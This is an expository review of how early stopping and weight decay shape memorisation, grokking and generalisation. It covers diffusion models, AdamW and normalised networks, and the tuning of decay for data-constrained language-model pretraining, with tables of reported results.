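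They also trained a VGG network, a standard deep image classifier, on pictures of aeroplanes and cars with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the mislabelled pictures fell at first and then climbed to 100%. Its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels, but this comparison measures how much the wrong labels hurt accuracy, not how much stopping early helps.

Both analyses agree with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's CIFAR-10 results for two-layer networks, which also got worse late in training, but they don't cover the deeper networks in that experiment. The delay that Montanari and Urbani describe can't fully explain the deeper networks' results either, because their test error didn't rise much even after they had memorised the random labels.

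### When diffusion models start to memorise

The time at which memorisation begins matters a great deal for diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise from training images. A model that fits its training objective exactly can only reproduce its training images, yet large models usually produce new ones.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, attribute much of this to training time. They trained a network with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale face images of 32 × 32 pixels. At regular points during training, they generated 10,000 images and compared them with the training set. They counted an image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

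Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training images. Memorised images began to appear after about 300 steps per training image. That is about 300,000 steps with 1,024 images and nearly 10 million with 32,768, which leaves a wide interval in which the model generates good, new images. By the same estimate, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images starts memorising before it generates good images, so no stopping time gives good images without memorisation.

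Each step used up to 512 images, so with larger training sets, 300 steps per image always amounts to about 150,000 passes over the data. Repetition could therefore explain why memorisation began later with more images. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues also trained on all the images at every step, so that after a given number of steps every model had seen each of its images equally often. Memorisation still began later with more images, in proportion to their number.

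They explain the delay with a random-feature model, which learns each direction at its own speed. When the model has many more parameters than examples, the speeds fall into two well-separated groups. The fast directions capture what the images have in common, and their speed doesn't depend on n. The slow ones fit individual images and take time proportional to n. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) notes that parallel work by Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues reaches the same theoretical picture for the lazy regime, in which training hardly changes a network's weights.

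Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the time to good images and the time to memorisation, so the smallest training set that leaves a useful interval between them stayed about the same. These results cover only networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained mostly with stochastic gradient descent, whereas most diffusion models are trained with Adam. On synthetic data, Bonnaire and colleagues found the same two stages with Adam, but after far fewer steps, so the figure of 300 steps per image doesn't apply to Adam.

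## What weight decay does inside a neural network

A ridge penalty and weight decay differ under Adam and its variants, which are used to train most large networks. Much of what weight decay does in a network also has no counterpart in linear regression.

### Three update rules

Let w be a weight, g the gradient of the current batch's training loss with respect to w, and η the learning rate (the step size of earlier sections). In this section, λ is the decay coefficient that users set in training software. Network losses are averaged over the n training examples, so if the loss is half the average squared error, a decay coefficient of λ corresponds to a ridge penalty of nλ.

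Adding (λ/2)w² to the loss adds λw to the gradient, and one step of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) becomes

w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

The left-hand form is a step on the penalised loss and the right-hand form is weight decay. The two are equivalent, as already seen for ridge regression.

Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Apart from small corrections, its step is w ← w − ηm/√v. If we add the penalty to the loss, λw passes through both averages, and √v divides it along with everything else. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* introduced AdamW to avoid this. In that 2017 paper, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) compute m and v from the loss gradient alone and shrink the weight separately:

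w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/√v.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. Their loss gradients now average 1 and 0.05, and their values of √v are 10 and 0.5, respectively.

| Method | First weight after one step | Second weight after one step | Shrinkage due to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with penalty | 0.9890 | 0.9985 | 0.001 and 0.001 |
| Adam with penalty | 0.9989 | 0.9970 | 0.0001 and 0.002 |
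| AdamW | 0.9980 | 0.9980 | 0.001 and 0.001 |

Adam with a penalty can shrink one weight 20 times less than another, only because the first has had larger gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no penalty coefficient makes an optimiser like Adam take the same steps as weight decay.

Whether Adam with a penalty or AdamW is closer to ridge depends on whether one compares their final weights or how they shrink the weights during training. Adam with a penalty can converge only where g + λw = 0, which on a linear model is the ridge solution, though a real run may stop long before reaching it. AdamW shrinks every weight at the same rate, but if √v stays fixed, it converges where g + λ√v·w = 0, which is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each weight. In the example those penalties are 1 and 0.05, so AdamW penalises the weight with large gradients more.

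Loshchilov and Hutter report that decoupling weight decay gave a 15% relative improvement in test error over Adam with a penalty, using a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a low-resolution version of ImageNet. Decoupling also made tuning easier, because the best λ depended less on the learning rate.

Values of λ can be confusing to compare because weight decay has two conventions. Loshchilov and Hutter's original version multiplies the weight by 1 − λ, whereas PyTorch and most later papers use 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) states that the penalty and decay already stop being exactly equivalent under SGD with momentum, which also averages gradients over time. It proposes lowering λ in proportion to the learning rate as training proceeds, and reports steadier weight and gradient norms.

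### How long an update lasts

Each AdamW step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ. An update made k steps ago has therefore shrunk to (1 − ηλ)ᵏ, or about e^(−kηλ), of its original size. After 1/(ηλ) steps, 37% of it is left, and after 3/(ηλ) steps, 5% is left. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the memory time 1/(ηλ) is 10,000 steps.

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, describe the weights as a moving average of past updates. The contribution of the initial weights fades at the same rate as that of past updates. Weight decay therefore has little effect in a run much shorter than the average's memory time, while the initial weights have almost no influence by the end of a much longer run.

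In experiments with a residual network and a vision transformer trained on subsets of ImageNet with 80,000 to 1.28 million images, the best λ fell sharply as the dataset grew, but the best memory time, measured in passes over the data, changed little. Ridge regression on isotropic data gives the same pattern because the best ridge penalty doesn't depend on n. The best decay coefficient is therefore proportional to 1/n, and the memory time grows in proportion to the number of batches in one pass. AdamW isn't equivalent to ridge regression, so the agreement may be partly luck.

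The moving average is also only a simplified view, because each update depends on the weights at the time. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) note this limitation in *Power Lines*, but still find the memory time, measured as a fraction of the whole run, useful for choosing weight decay in language models.

### Weights that feed a normalisation layer

Many networks normalise the output of a layer before passing it on. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. If we double the layer's weights, the raw output and its standard deviation both double, so the normalised output stays the same.

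The usual argument for a penalty then fails, because dividing these weights by 10 cuts their penalty a hundredfold without changing any prediction. The penalty therefore does not favour one function over another. Van Laarhoven (2017) concluded in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that decay has no regularising effect on such weights and instead changes their effective learning rate.

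Changing the length of the weight vector has no effect on the loss. Doubling its length therefore halves the gradient, because a change of a given size now turns the vector through half the angle. An SGD step is then half as long, on a vector twice as long, so it turns the vector through a quarter of the original angle. In general, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖². Weight decay keeps this rate high by keeping ‖w‖ small. Without decay, the weights keep growing because every gradient is at right angles to them, so each step turns the vector less and learning slows down.

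With decay, the length settles. Let G be the size of the gradient when the weights have length 1. Each step adds η²G²/‖w‖² to the squared length, and decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². These balance when

‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ),

and each step then turns the weights through an angle of about

ηG/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle √(2ηλ) is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. It does not depend on the size of the gradient. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) reports the same expression for the effective learning rate.

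The formulas in van Laarhoven's paper give a settled rate of √(ηλ), up to a constant, although the paper mistakenly prints √(η/λ). Its experiments also fit √(ηλ). In a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, as expected if only the product ηλ matters. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every step, λ made almost no difference until it was very large.

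None of this applies to weights that are not followed by normalisation, such as those of the output layer in most networks. Decay on these weights still limits the size of the predictions.

### Many passes over the data

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, look for an explanation of weight decay that doesn't depend on normalisation. They separately analyse networks trained on each example many times and language models trained on most of their data once.

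ResNet-18 was trained for many epochs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, two sets of small images. Some runs with different learning rates ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalised loss, but different test errors. The runs that began with a large learning rate had lower test errors, which the final value of the ridge objective cannot explain.

Their explanation starts from the fact that the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, reaches zero only if the weights grow without limit, as in the logistic regression of an earlier section. Decay stops that growth, which keeps the loss above zero. The gradients from different batches then continue to disagree, and SGD stays noisy. D’Angelo and colleagues conjecture that this noise acts like an extra penalty,

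ησ²‖J‖²,

where σ is the scale of the noise and J measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On this account, decay improves test error by keeping the noise alive, and the noise leads to less sensitive networks.

Their measurements fit the conjecture. Settings of η and λ with the same product gave similar test errors on Tiny ImageNet. As ηλ rose, the sensitivity ‖J‖ of the averaged weights fell steadily, while the test error fell and then rose, with its minimum at about ηλ = 0.005. The formula above gives a memory of only 200 steps at that value. The benefit also depended on removing the noise at the end, by averaging the weights over many steps or lowering the learning rate. But the conjecture has no proof, and the experiments would also fit other penalties that grow with ηλ.

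### One pass of text

A language model that sees each piece of text about once has little chance to overfit it. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, for 50,000 steps on web text and found almost no gap between training and test loss, even without weight decay. Decay still lowered the final training loss at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3. A ridge penalty cannot lower the training loss of a fully trained linear model, because the unpenalised fit already minimises it.

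Weight decay improved the optimisation here. Adam's step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is roughly η/‖w‖. By shrinking the weights, decay makes the steps larger relative to them. Early in training, these larger steps add noise, and the loss is higher with decay than without. Later, as the learning rate falls, the noise fades but the progress from the larger steps remains.

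To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues switched decay off and raised the learning rate at each step so that η/‖w‖ matched that of a run with decay. The two loss curves were almost identical. Adding a plain penalty to the loss worked about as well as AdamW's decoupled decay, so decoupling was not the important factor.

The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the 16-bit number format common in training language models, the run without decay diverged. With a longer context and a learning rate of 0.001, the loss spiked late in training in all three runs without decay and never recovered, whereas decay kept training stable. This stability may be the most practical reason to use weight decay when training in low precision.

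D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they write "seldom". "Never" is too strong, because Zhang and colleagues' small AlexNet could fit random labels without weight decay but not with it, so decay did limit what that network could memorise. D'Angelo and colleagues also note that they lacked the resources for truly large runs.

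### Curvature during training

In gradient descent, the curvature of the loss limits the step size η. Along a direction with curvature S, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηS, so the iterates diverge if S exceeds 2/η. During training, the largest curvature, called the sharpness, tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there while the loss goes up and down. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

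A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so one would expect decay only to lower the limit on the sharpness of the unpenalised loss to 2/η − λ. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found larger effects when they trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Decay slowed the rise in sharpness in every architecture they tried. In convolutional networks, the sharpness still reached the usual limit, but its oscillations died down faster.

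Fully connected networks behaved differently once λ passed a critical value. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the sharpness was predicted to settle at 99.98 but settled at about 80. Test loss was no worse.

Saether and colleagues trace the difference to how decay affects the sharpness as it pulls the weights towards zero. If moving towards zero lowers the sharpness, decay pushes it down at every step, against the tendency of training to raise it. A strong enough push stops the sharpness from rising before it reaches the limit. The push became strong enough in the fully connected networks but not in the convolutional ones.

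The loss in the fully connected networks still oscillated when the sharpness was well below 2/η, so low sharpness did not mean that training was smooth. The theory also tracks only one direction of high curvature at a time, and the networks were small.

### Neurons that merge into groups

Decay can also change which features a network learns. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron computes a·ReLU(wx + c). Its amplitude is A = |a|r, where r is the length of (w, c). Under gradient flow with decay, a² − r² shrinks as e^(−2λt), so |a| and r end up equal. The neuron's penalty, (λ/2)(a² + r²), then equals λA.

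The penalty on squared weights therefore acts as a penalty on unsquared amplitudes. Like the lasso, it favours solutions with few nonzero terms, which here means functions that need few distinct neurons.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, analyse how training gets there. Their main example has 200 neurons, only four training points and a target made of two ReLU functions. The weights start large, so the network can fit the data without changing its features much. It then goes through three stages:

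1. **Fitting.** The training loss reaches its minimum at epoch 447, while the neurons still point in many directions.
2. **Compression.** Decay shrinks the amplitudes until they level off, at around epoch 16,000.
3. **Condensation.** The neurons turn towards a few shared directions, and by epoch 80,000 they form tight groups. The fitted function is then close to the target.

What turns the neurons after the data are fitted? Decay always leaves a small training error. If K is the matrix that determines how fast the network's predictions on the training examples change during training, this error is close to

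−λ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

which is the training error of ridge regression with K in place of XXᵀ. It pulls each neuron towards one of a limited number of directions. As decay shrinks the weights, K shrinks too, so the remaining error grows and the pull gets stronger. Without decay, the error would go to zero and the pull would vanish with it.

The theorems cover inputs with a single coordinate and rely on assumptions that Xu and colleagues based partly on their experiments. The researchers also trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, with λ = 0.8. Its attention weights aligned similarly, and it did much better on held-out combinations of symbols than the same model without weight decay.

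### Grokking

In the 200-neuron example, test loss fell long after the network had fitted its training data. This is called grokking, and Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become close to perfect.

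A linear model shows how decay can cause such a delay. When d exceeds n, gradient descent without decay never changes the starting weights in the directions that the training data leave undetermined. With decay, they shrink by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, and nothing else acts on them. Suppose the features are isotropic, the true coefficients in those directions are zero, and the starting weights there add 100 to the excess risk. That contribution falls as e^(−2ηλk), so it takes

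ln(100)/(2ηλ) ≈ 2.3/(ηλ)

steps to come down to 1. Training error is low almost from the beginning. With η = 0.001, the wait is about 23,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and 2,300 at λ = 1.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves this kind of model exactly with momentum β and finds a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports that a different group, led by Xu, proved that grokking occurs in overparameterised ridge regression.

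The same arithmetic works surprisingly well for transformers. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and ten random seeds for each λ. If decay alone shrank the squared weight norm from its value at memorisation to its value after grokking, the delay would be the logarithm of the ratio of the first value to the second, divided by 2ηλ. The last column gives this delay, calculated from the paper's measured norms.

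| λ | Runs that grokked | Steps between memorising and grokking | Delay if decay alone acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | about 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | about 4,200 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | about 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | about 1,000 | 1,140 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

At λ = 2, only three runs grokked, and they took more than 40,000 steps on average. Too much decay prevents the network from holding a good solution.

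Verma's *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) found the same three ranges. Almost no run grokked below λ ≈ 0.016, the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 to 83 at λ = 2, and training collapsed at λ = 10. The lower boundary depends partly on how long training runs. At λ = 0.01 and η = 0.001 the memory time is 100,000 steps, so decay has little effect in a shorter run.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against weight norm and found that training loss was typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data at a norm where test loss is high, and generalise only after the norm comes down. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to remove it from the arithmetic tasks.

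Interventions suggest the same. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) froze the weight norm or switched off decay partway through training in six runs, none of which grokked, while all three unaltered runs did. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, at λ = 3, the network grokked at a norm of about 49 whether the learning rate was low or high, although the time taken varied sevenfold. At λ = 0.3 the norm at grokking was 63, so the task alone does not determine the threshold.

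### Is decay necessary for grokking?

Weight decay more than halved the amount of training data the network needed to generalise in most of Power and colleagues' experiments, compared with most other changes to the training. But the network in their million-step run generalised without weight decay, so something else can evidently have the same effect, more slowly.

In the linear model, only decay moves the hidden weights, but a network's features can keep changing without it after the network fits the training labels. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which the delay persists without decay, and decay determines whether the network can reach a given test error. The six altered runs above show only that decay was necessary within the time allowed.

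*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* points out that the delay scales as 1/(ηλ) both in models with fixed features and in networks that learn new ones. Telling them apart therefore requires measuring whether the features change.

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) give a more general account in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*. They split the test error into three parts, due to the data, imperfect fitting, and how much the learned function varies between training points. Grokking occurs if the fitting error becomes small before the variation has decayed and the network stays near a good fit for long enough. These are sufficient conditions derived from upper bounds, so they don't predict when a particular network will grok.

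### Test accuracy that falls again

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reported that a grokked network's test accuracy fell again after about ten million steps of training on the same data without weight decay.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, studied overfitting after grokking in three settings. One was a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, with starting weights eight times their usual size. Without weight decay, the network grokked and then its test accuracy fell. After ten million steps it classified 99.2% of its training digits correctly but only 50.33% of the test digits. In another setting, a transformer trained on modular addition, average test accuracy fell from 97% in the grokked phase to 68% afterwards.

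With λ = 0.01, the digit network still declined, but much more mildly. The learning rate was 0.0005, so the memory time was 200,000 steps, and the run lasted about fifty times as long. By the end, decay had erased the starting weights and everything the network had learned in its first few million steps. The late decline therefore probably came from later updates rather than being left over from early training.

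Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any pattern of rows and columns, and compared the result with what random-matrix theory predicts for such a matrix. The two agreed before and during grokking. During the decline in test accuracy, a few singular values lay far outside the predicted range. The first layer had about 7.5 of these outliers on average without weight decay and 2 with it. Removing them during further training raised test accuracy from 50.33% to 64.46%, while ordinary further training left it at 50.75%. So the outliers account for only part of the decline.

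Stronger decay doesn't reliably prevent late losses of accuracy either. Verma trained 20 transformers for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four strengths. All five kept their accuracy at λ = 0.1, four at 0.5, three at 1.0 and four at 2.0. Five runs per setting are too few to rank the strengths, but some networks lost accuracy even at strengths that had made them grok quickly.

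## Weight decay and model size in language models

Developers usually train a language model on each piece of text about once, and in that case weight decay mainly helps the optimiser. This may change, because the supply of text is growing much more slowly than computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about 3% a year in web text and fourfold a year in the computing power used for training. Developers who run out of new text have to repeat old text, and they then need weight decay to limit overfitting.

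Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss in this section is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 3.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 30. N is the number of parameters, and λ is again the decay coefficient set in AdamW, usually 0.1.

### One pass over the text

Under AdamW, an update to the weights lasts about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. A run on D tokens with B tokens per batch has D/B steps, so this memory time is a fraction

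B/(ηλD)

of the run. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, each for a single pass, and looked for the fraction that gave the lowest loss.

For a model with 610 million parameters, the best fraction stayed about the same as the batch size rose from 63 to 2,016 sequences, so the best weight decay λ was proportional to the batch size. A larger batch means fewer steps, so each step has to shrink the weights more. Raising the learning rate η would also keep the fraction constant, but training became unstable above a certain value of η.

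The best fraction does depend on how much text there is per parameter:

best fraction = 1.084 (D/N)^(−0.527).

At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a given amount of computing, the memory time should be 22% of the run, and at 1,280 tokens per parameter it should be 2.5%. Multiplying this fraction by D gives a best memory of about √(DN) tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens, the memory should cover about the last 4.5 billion.

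For a given model, batch size and learning rate, training on seven times as much text lowers the best λ by a factor of about 2.5. Model size matters less. In the formula, ηλ falls roughly as 1/√N, but Bergsma and colleagues also lower η in proportion to the model's width. If a model grows only in width, N grows roughly as the width squared, so λ hardly changes.

Tuning λ lowers the loss only slightly at ordinary batch sizes. For the 610-million-parameter model, it lowered the loss from 2.573 to 2.570 with 504 sequences per batch, but from 2.923 to 2.891 with 8,064.

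### Decay that helps later fine-tuning

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model by training it further on examples of particular tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) asked whether the decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss also gives the best model after fine-tuning. They pretrained models from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families at several strengths of decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, six of which tested reasoning in fields such as mathematics and medicine.

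| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ for reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best λ for pretraining loss falls as the amount of text per parameter rises, as Bergsma and colleagues' law predicts. In every row, the best λ for performance after fine-tuning is at least as high as the best λ for pretraining loss. In the last row, pretraining with λ = 0.3 instead of 0.1 raised the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model performed noticeably better after fine-tuning.

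Han and colleagues also compared each finished OLMo-2 model's loss on its training text with its loss on new text. The gap shrank steadily as λ rose, so decay reduces overfitting even in a single pass over the data. A linear classifier could also identify properties such as a text's topic more accurately from the internal representations of models trained with more decay. Either effect could explain the better fine-tuning, but the experiments don't show that either one does.

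### A larger model that does worse

Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. The largest had seven parameters per training token, 140 times the compute-efficient ratio.

They first kept λ at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each model size. Repeating the text lowered the loss at first, but too many passes raised the 300-million-parameter model's loss on new text. Making the model about ten times larger improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The lowest loss from this recipe was about 3.75.

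Choosing the number of passes is similar to early stopping, except that here each run had its own learning-rate schedule that ended at zero. Choosing the number of passes did not by itself make larger models better. When all the models trained for four passes, the larger ones had lower training loss but higher loss on new text, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The largest model's odd shape may account for part of the poor result. It had 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model had 24. Kim and colleagues had used their software's default settings and noticed this only after most of the runs.

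### Tuning decay for each size

Kim and colleagues then tuned λ together with the learning rate and the number of passes. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 6.4, each double the last, and numbers of passes in powers of two. They changed one setting at a time from the best run so far and stopped when no single change lowered the loss. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their settings, with a batch of 64 sequences and about 763 steps per pass.

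| Parameters | Learning rate η | Passes | Best λ | ηλ | Memory time, in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.0024 | 0.55 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.0048 | 0.27 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.0032 | 0.41 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.0032 | 0.41 |

With these settings, the loss fell with every increase in size. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so the predicted loss of an infinitely large model is 3.43. This limit is extrapolated from a curve with three constants fitted to only four points, though repeating the runs with different random seeds moved it by at most 0.02. The tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the λ = 0.1 recipe would with about twice as much text, a comparison that requires no extrapolation.

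The best λ rises with model size, but the fraction ηλ by which AdamW shrinks the weights at each step does not rise steadily. It goes from 0.0024 to 0.0048, then down to 0.0032. Neighbouring values of λ in the search were a factor of two apart, and neighbouring learning rates about a factor of three, so the four products are the same to within the precision of the search. Larger models needed a larger λ mainly because they needed a lower learning rate.

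The change from the default was much greater than the 32-fold rise in λ suggests. For the 300-million-parameter model, the best run with λ = 0.1 used η = 0.001 and eight passes. Its memory time was 10,000 steps, longer than the whole run of about 6,100. Because the learning rate also falls during training, decay shrank the starting weights by only about a quarter over the run. At λ = 1.6 and η = 0.003, the memory time is about 210 steps.

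The law for one-pass training does not predict these settings. If we count repeated tokens as new, it predicts that the largest model's memory should be about as long as its training run, but the tuned memory is about twenty times shorter.

The loss no longer fell steadily with model size when λ was fixed at 0.8, a large value that was best for the smallest model, even though the other settings were tuned. Weight decay also gave no benefit when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Decay pulls weights towards zero, so it may have erased some of what the model had already learned.

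### How the best decay changes with the amount of text

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar search for five model sizes and four amounts of text. These were the best values of λ:

| Parameters | 100 million tokens | 200 million | 300 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 140 million | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
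| 257 million | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 664 million | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

For four of the five model sizes, training on four times as much text reduced the best λ to a quarter of its value. The best learning rate for each size was the same for every amount of text, so ηλ fell by the same factor. The ratio of parameters to tokens explains most of the variation in the best λ across the table. For example, the best λ is 0.4 for 72 million parameters on 100 million tokens, for 140 million on 200 million, and for 257 million on 400 million. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern over a wider range, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. When they kept the ratio constant, the best λ stayed near 0.8 and the best number of passes through the data stayed near 16.

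### The cost of each extra pass

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The best known, which Hoffmann and co-authors published in 2022, is

loss = E + F/N^α + G/D^β.

No model's loss can go below E. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. The law counts a repeated token as a new one, so it predicts that extra passes over the same text always lower the loss. In 2023 Muennighoff and co-authors changed the law so that each further repetition of a token counts for less, but repetition never raises the loss in their version either.

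Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, keep the first law and add a term for overfitting:

P · R · N/U.

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and P is a fitted coefficient. The models had 15 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes. For runs on repeated text with λ = 0.1, the new law explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 law.

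They fitted the law separately for four strengths of decay:

| λ | Overfitting coefficient P | Floor E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts P by about 70%, but it also raises the floor. For a model with 250 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens once, the fitted law gives a loss of 2.82 with λ = 0.1 and 2.97 with λ = 1.0, so stronger decay is worse when text is plentiful. If the same model makes eight passes over 100 million tokens, the losses are 3.68 and 3.45, so stronger decay is better when the model has to repeat its text.

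The law also gives the best number of passes, which for the same model and 100 million tokens is about 6 with λ = 0.1 and about 13 with λ = 1.0. With 200 million tokens and eight passes, adding parameters starts to hurt at about 250 million parameters with λ = 0.1 and at about 670 million with λ = 1.0. This agrees with the reversal that Kim and colleagues saw with weak decay, although their training set-up was different.

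Switching to a more heavily filtered set of web text changed P by only 5%, so the coefficient depends much more on weight decay than on the choice between these two training corpora.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested the law on models they had not used to fit it. They used a more flexible form of the overfitting term, with separate exponents for R, N and U, to choose the model size and number of passes for a given amount of text and compute. The table gives the perplexity (e raised to the loss, so lower is better) of the resulting models. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

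| Unique tokens | Computing | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 | 23.4 (350 million parameters, 6 passes) | 22.9 (350 million, 6 passes) |
| 250 million | 5 | 22.9 (700 million, 5 passes) | 21.7 (550 million, 6 passes) |
| 250 million | 10 | 23.1 (3 billion, 2 passes) | 20.3 (1 billion, 6 passes) |
| 500 million | 10 | 18.5 (700 million, 5 passes) | 18.8 (830 million, 4 passes) |
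| 500 million | 30 | 18.2 (5 billion, 2 passes) | 16.6 (2.5 billion, 4 passes) |

The law predicted that λ = 1.0 would overtake λ = 0.1 at about 3 units of computing for 250 million tokens and about 10 for 500 million. Near those points the two strengths did about equally well, and beyond them λ = 1.0 did better. With λ = 0.1 and 250 million tokens, doubling the computing from 5 to 10 units brought no improvement.

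The choice of model size also affected perplexity. With 500 million tokens, 20 units of computing and λ = 0.1, the new law gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes over the data, which reached a perplexity of 17.7. Hoffmann's law gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, with a perplexity of 20.4, and the 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, with a perplexity of 19.3.

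The values of λ in this work do not carry over to the experiments of Kim and colleagues. Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0002 throughout, so λ = 1.0 shrinks the weights by a fraction of 0.0002 per step, less than a tenth of the shrinkage in any of Kim's tuned runs. Because the learning rate was fixed, the table of P values shows the effect of decay only at that rate, and the best trade-off might differ at others.

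### Ensembles against larger models

When the amount of text is fixed, extra computing can go towards an ensemble instead of a larger model. An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and averaged the logarithms of their predicted probabilities. As they added models, the loss approached a limit, and the remaining gap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of models.

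| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Estimated loss limit |
|---|---|
| One model of unlimited size, tuned decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, each with the best settings for a single model | 3.34 |
| The same, with half the decay and twice the passes | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The members still have to be large enough. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a limit above 3.43.

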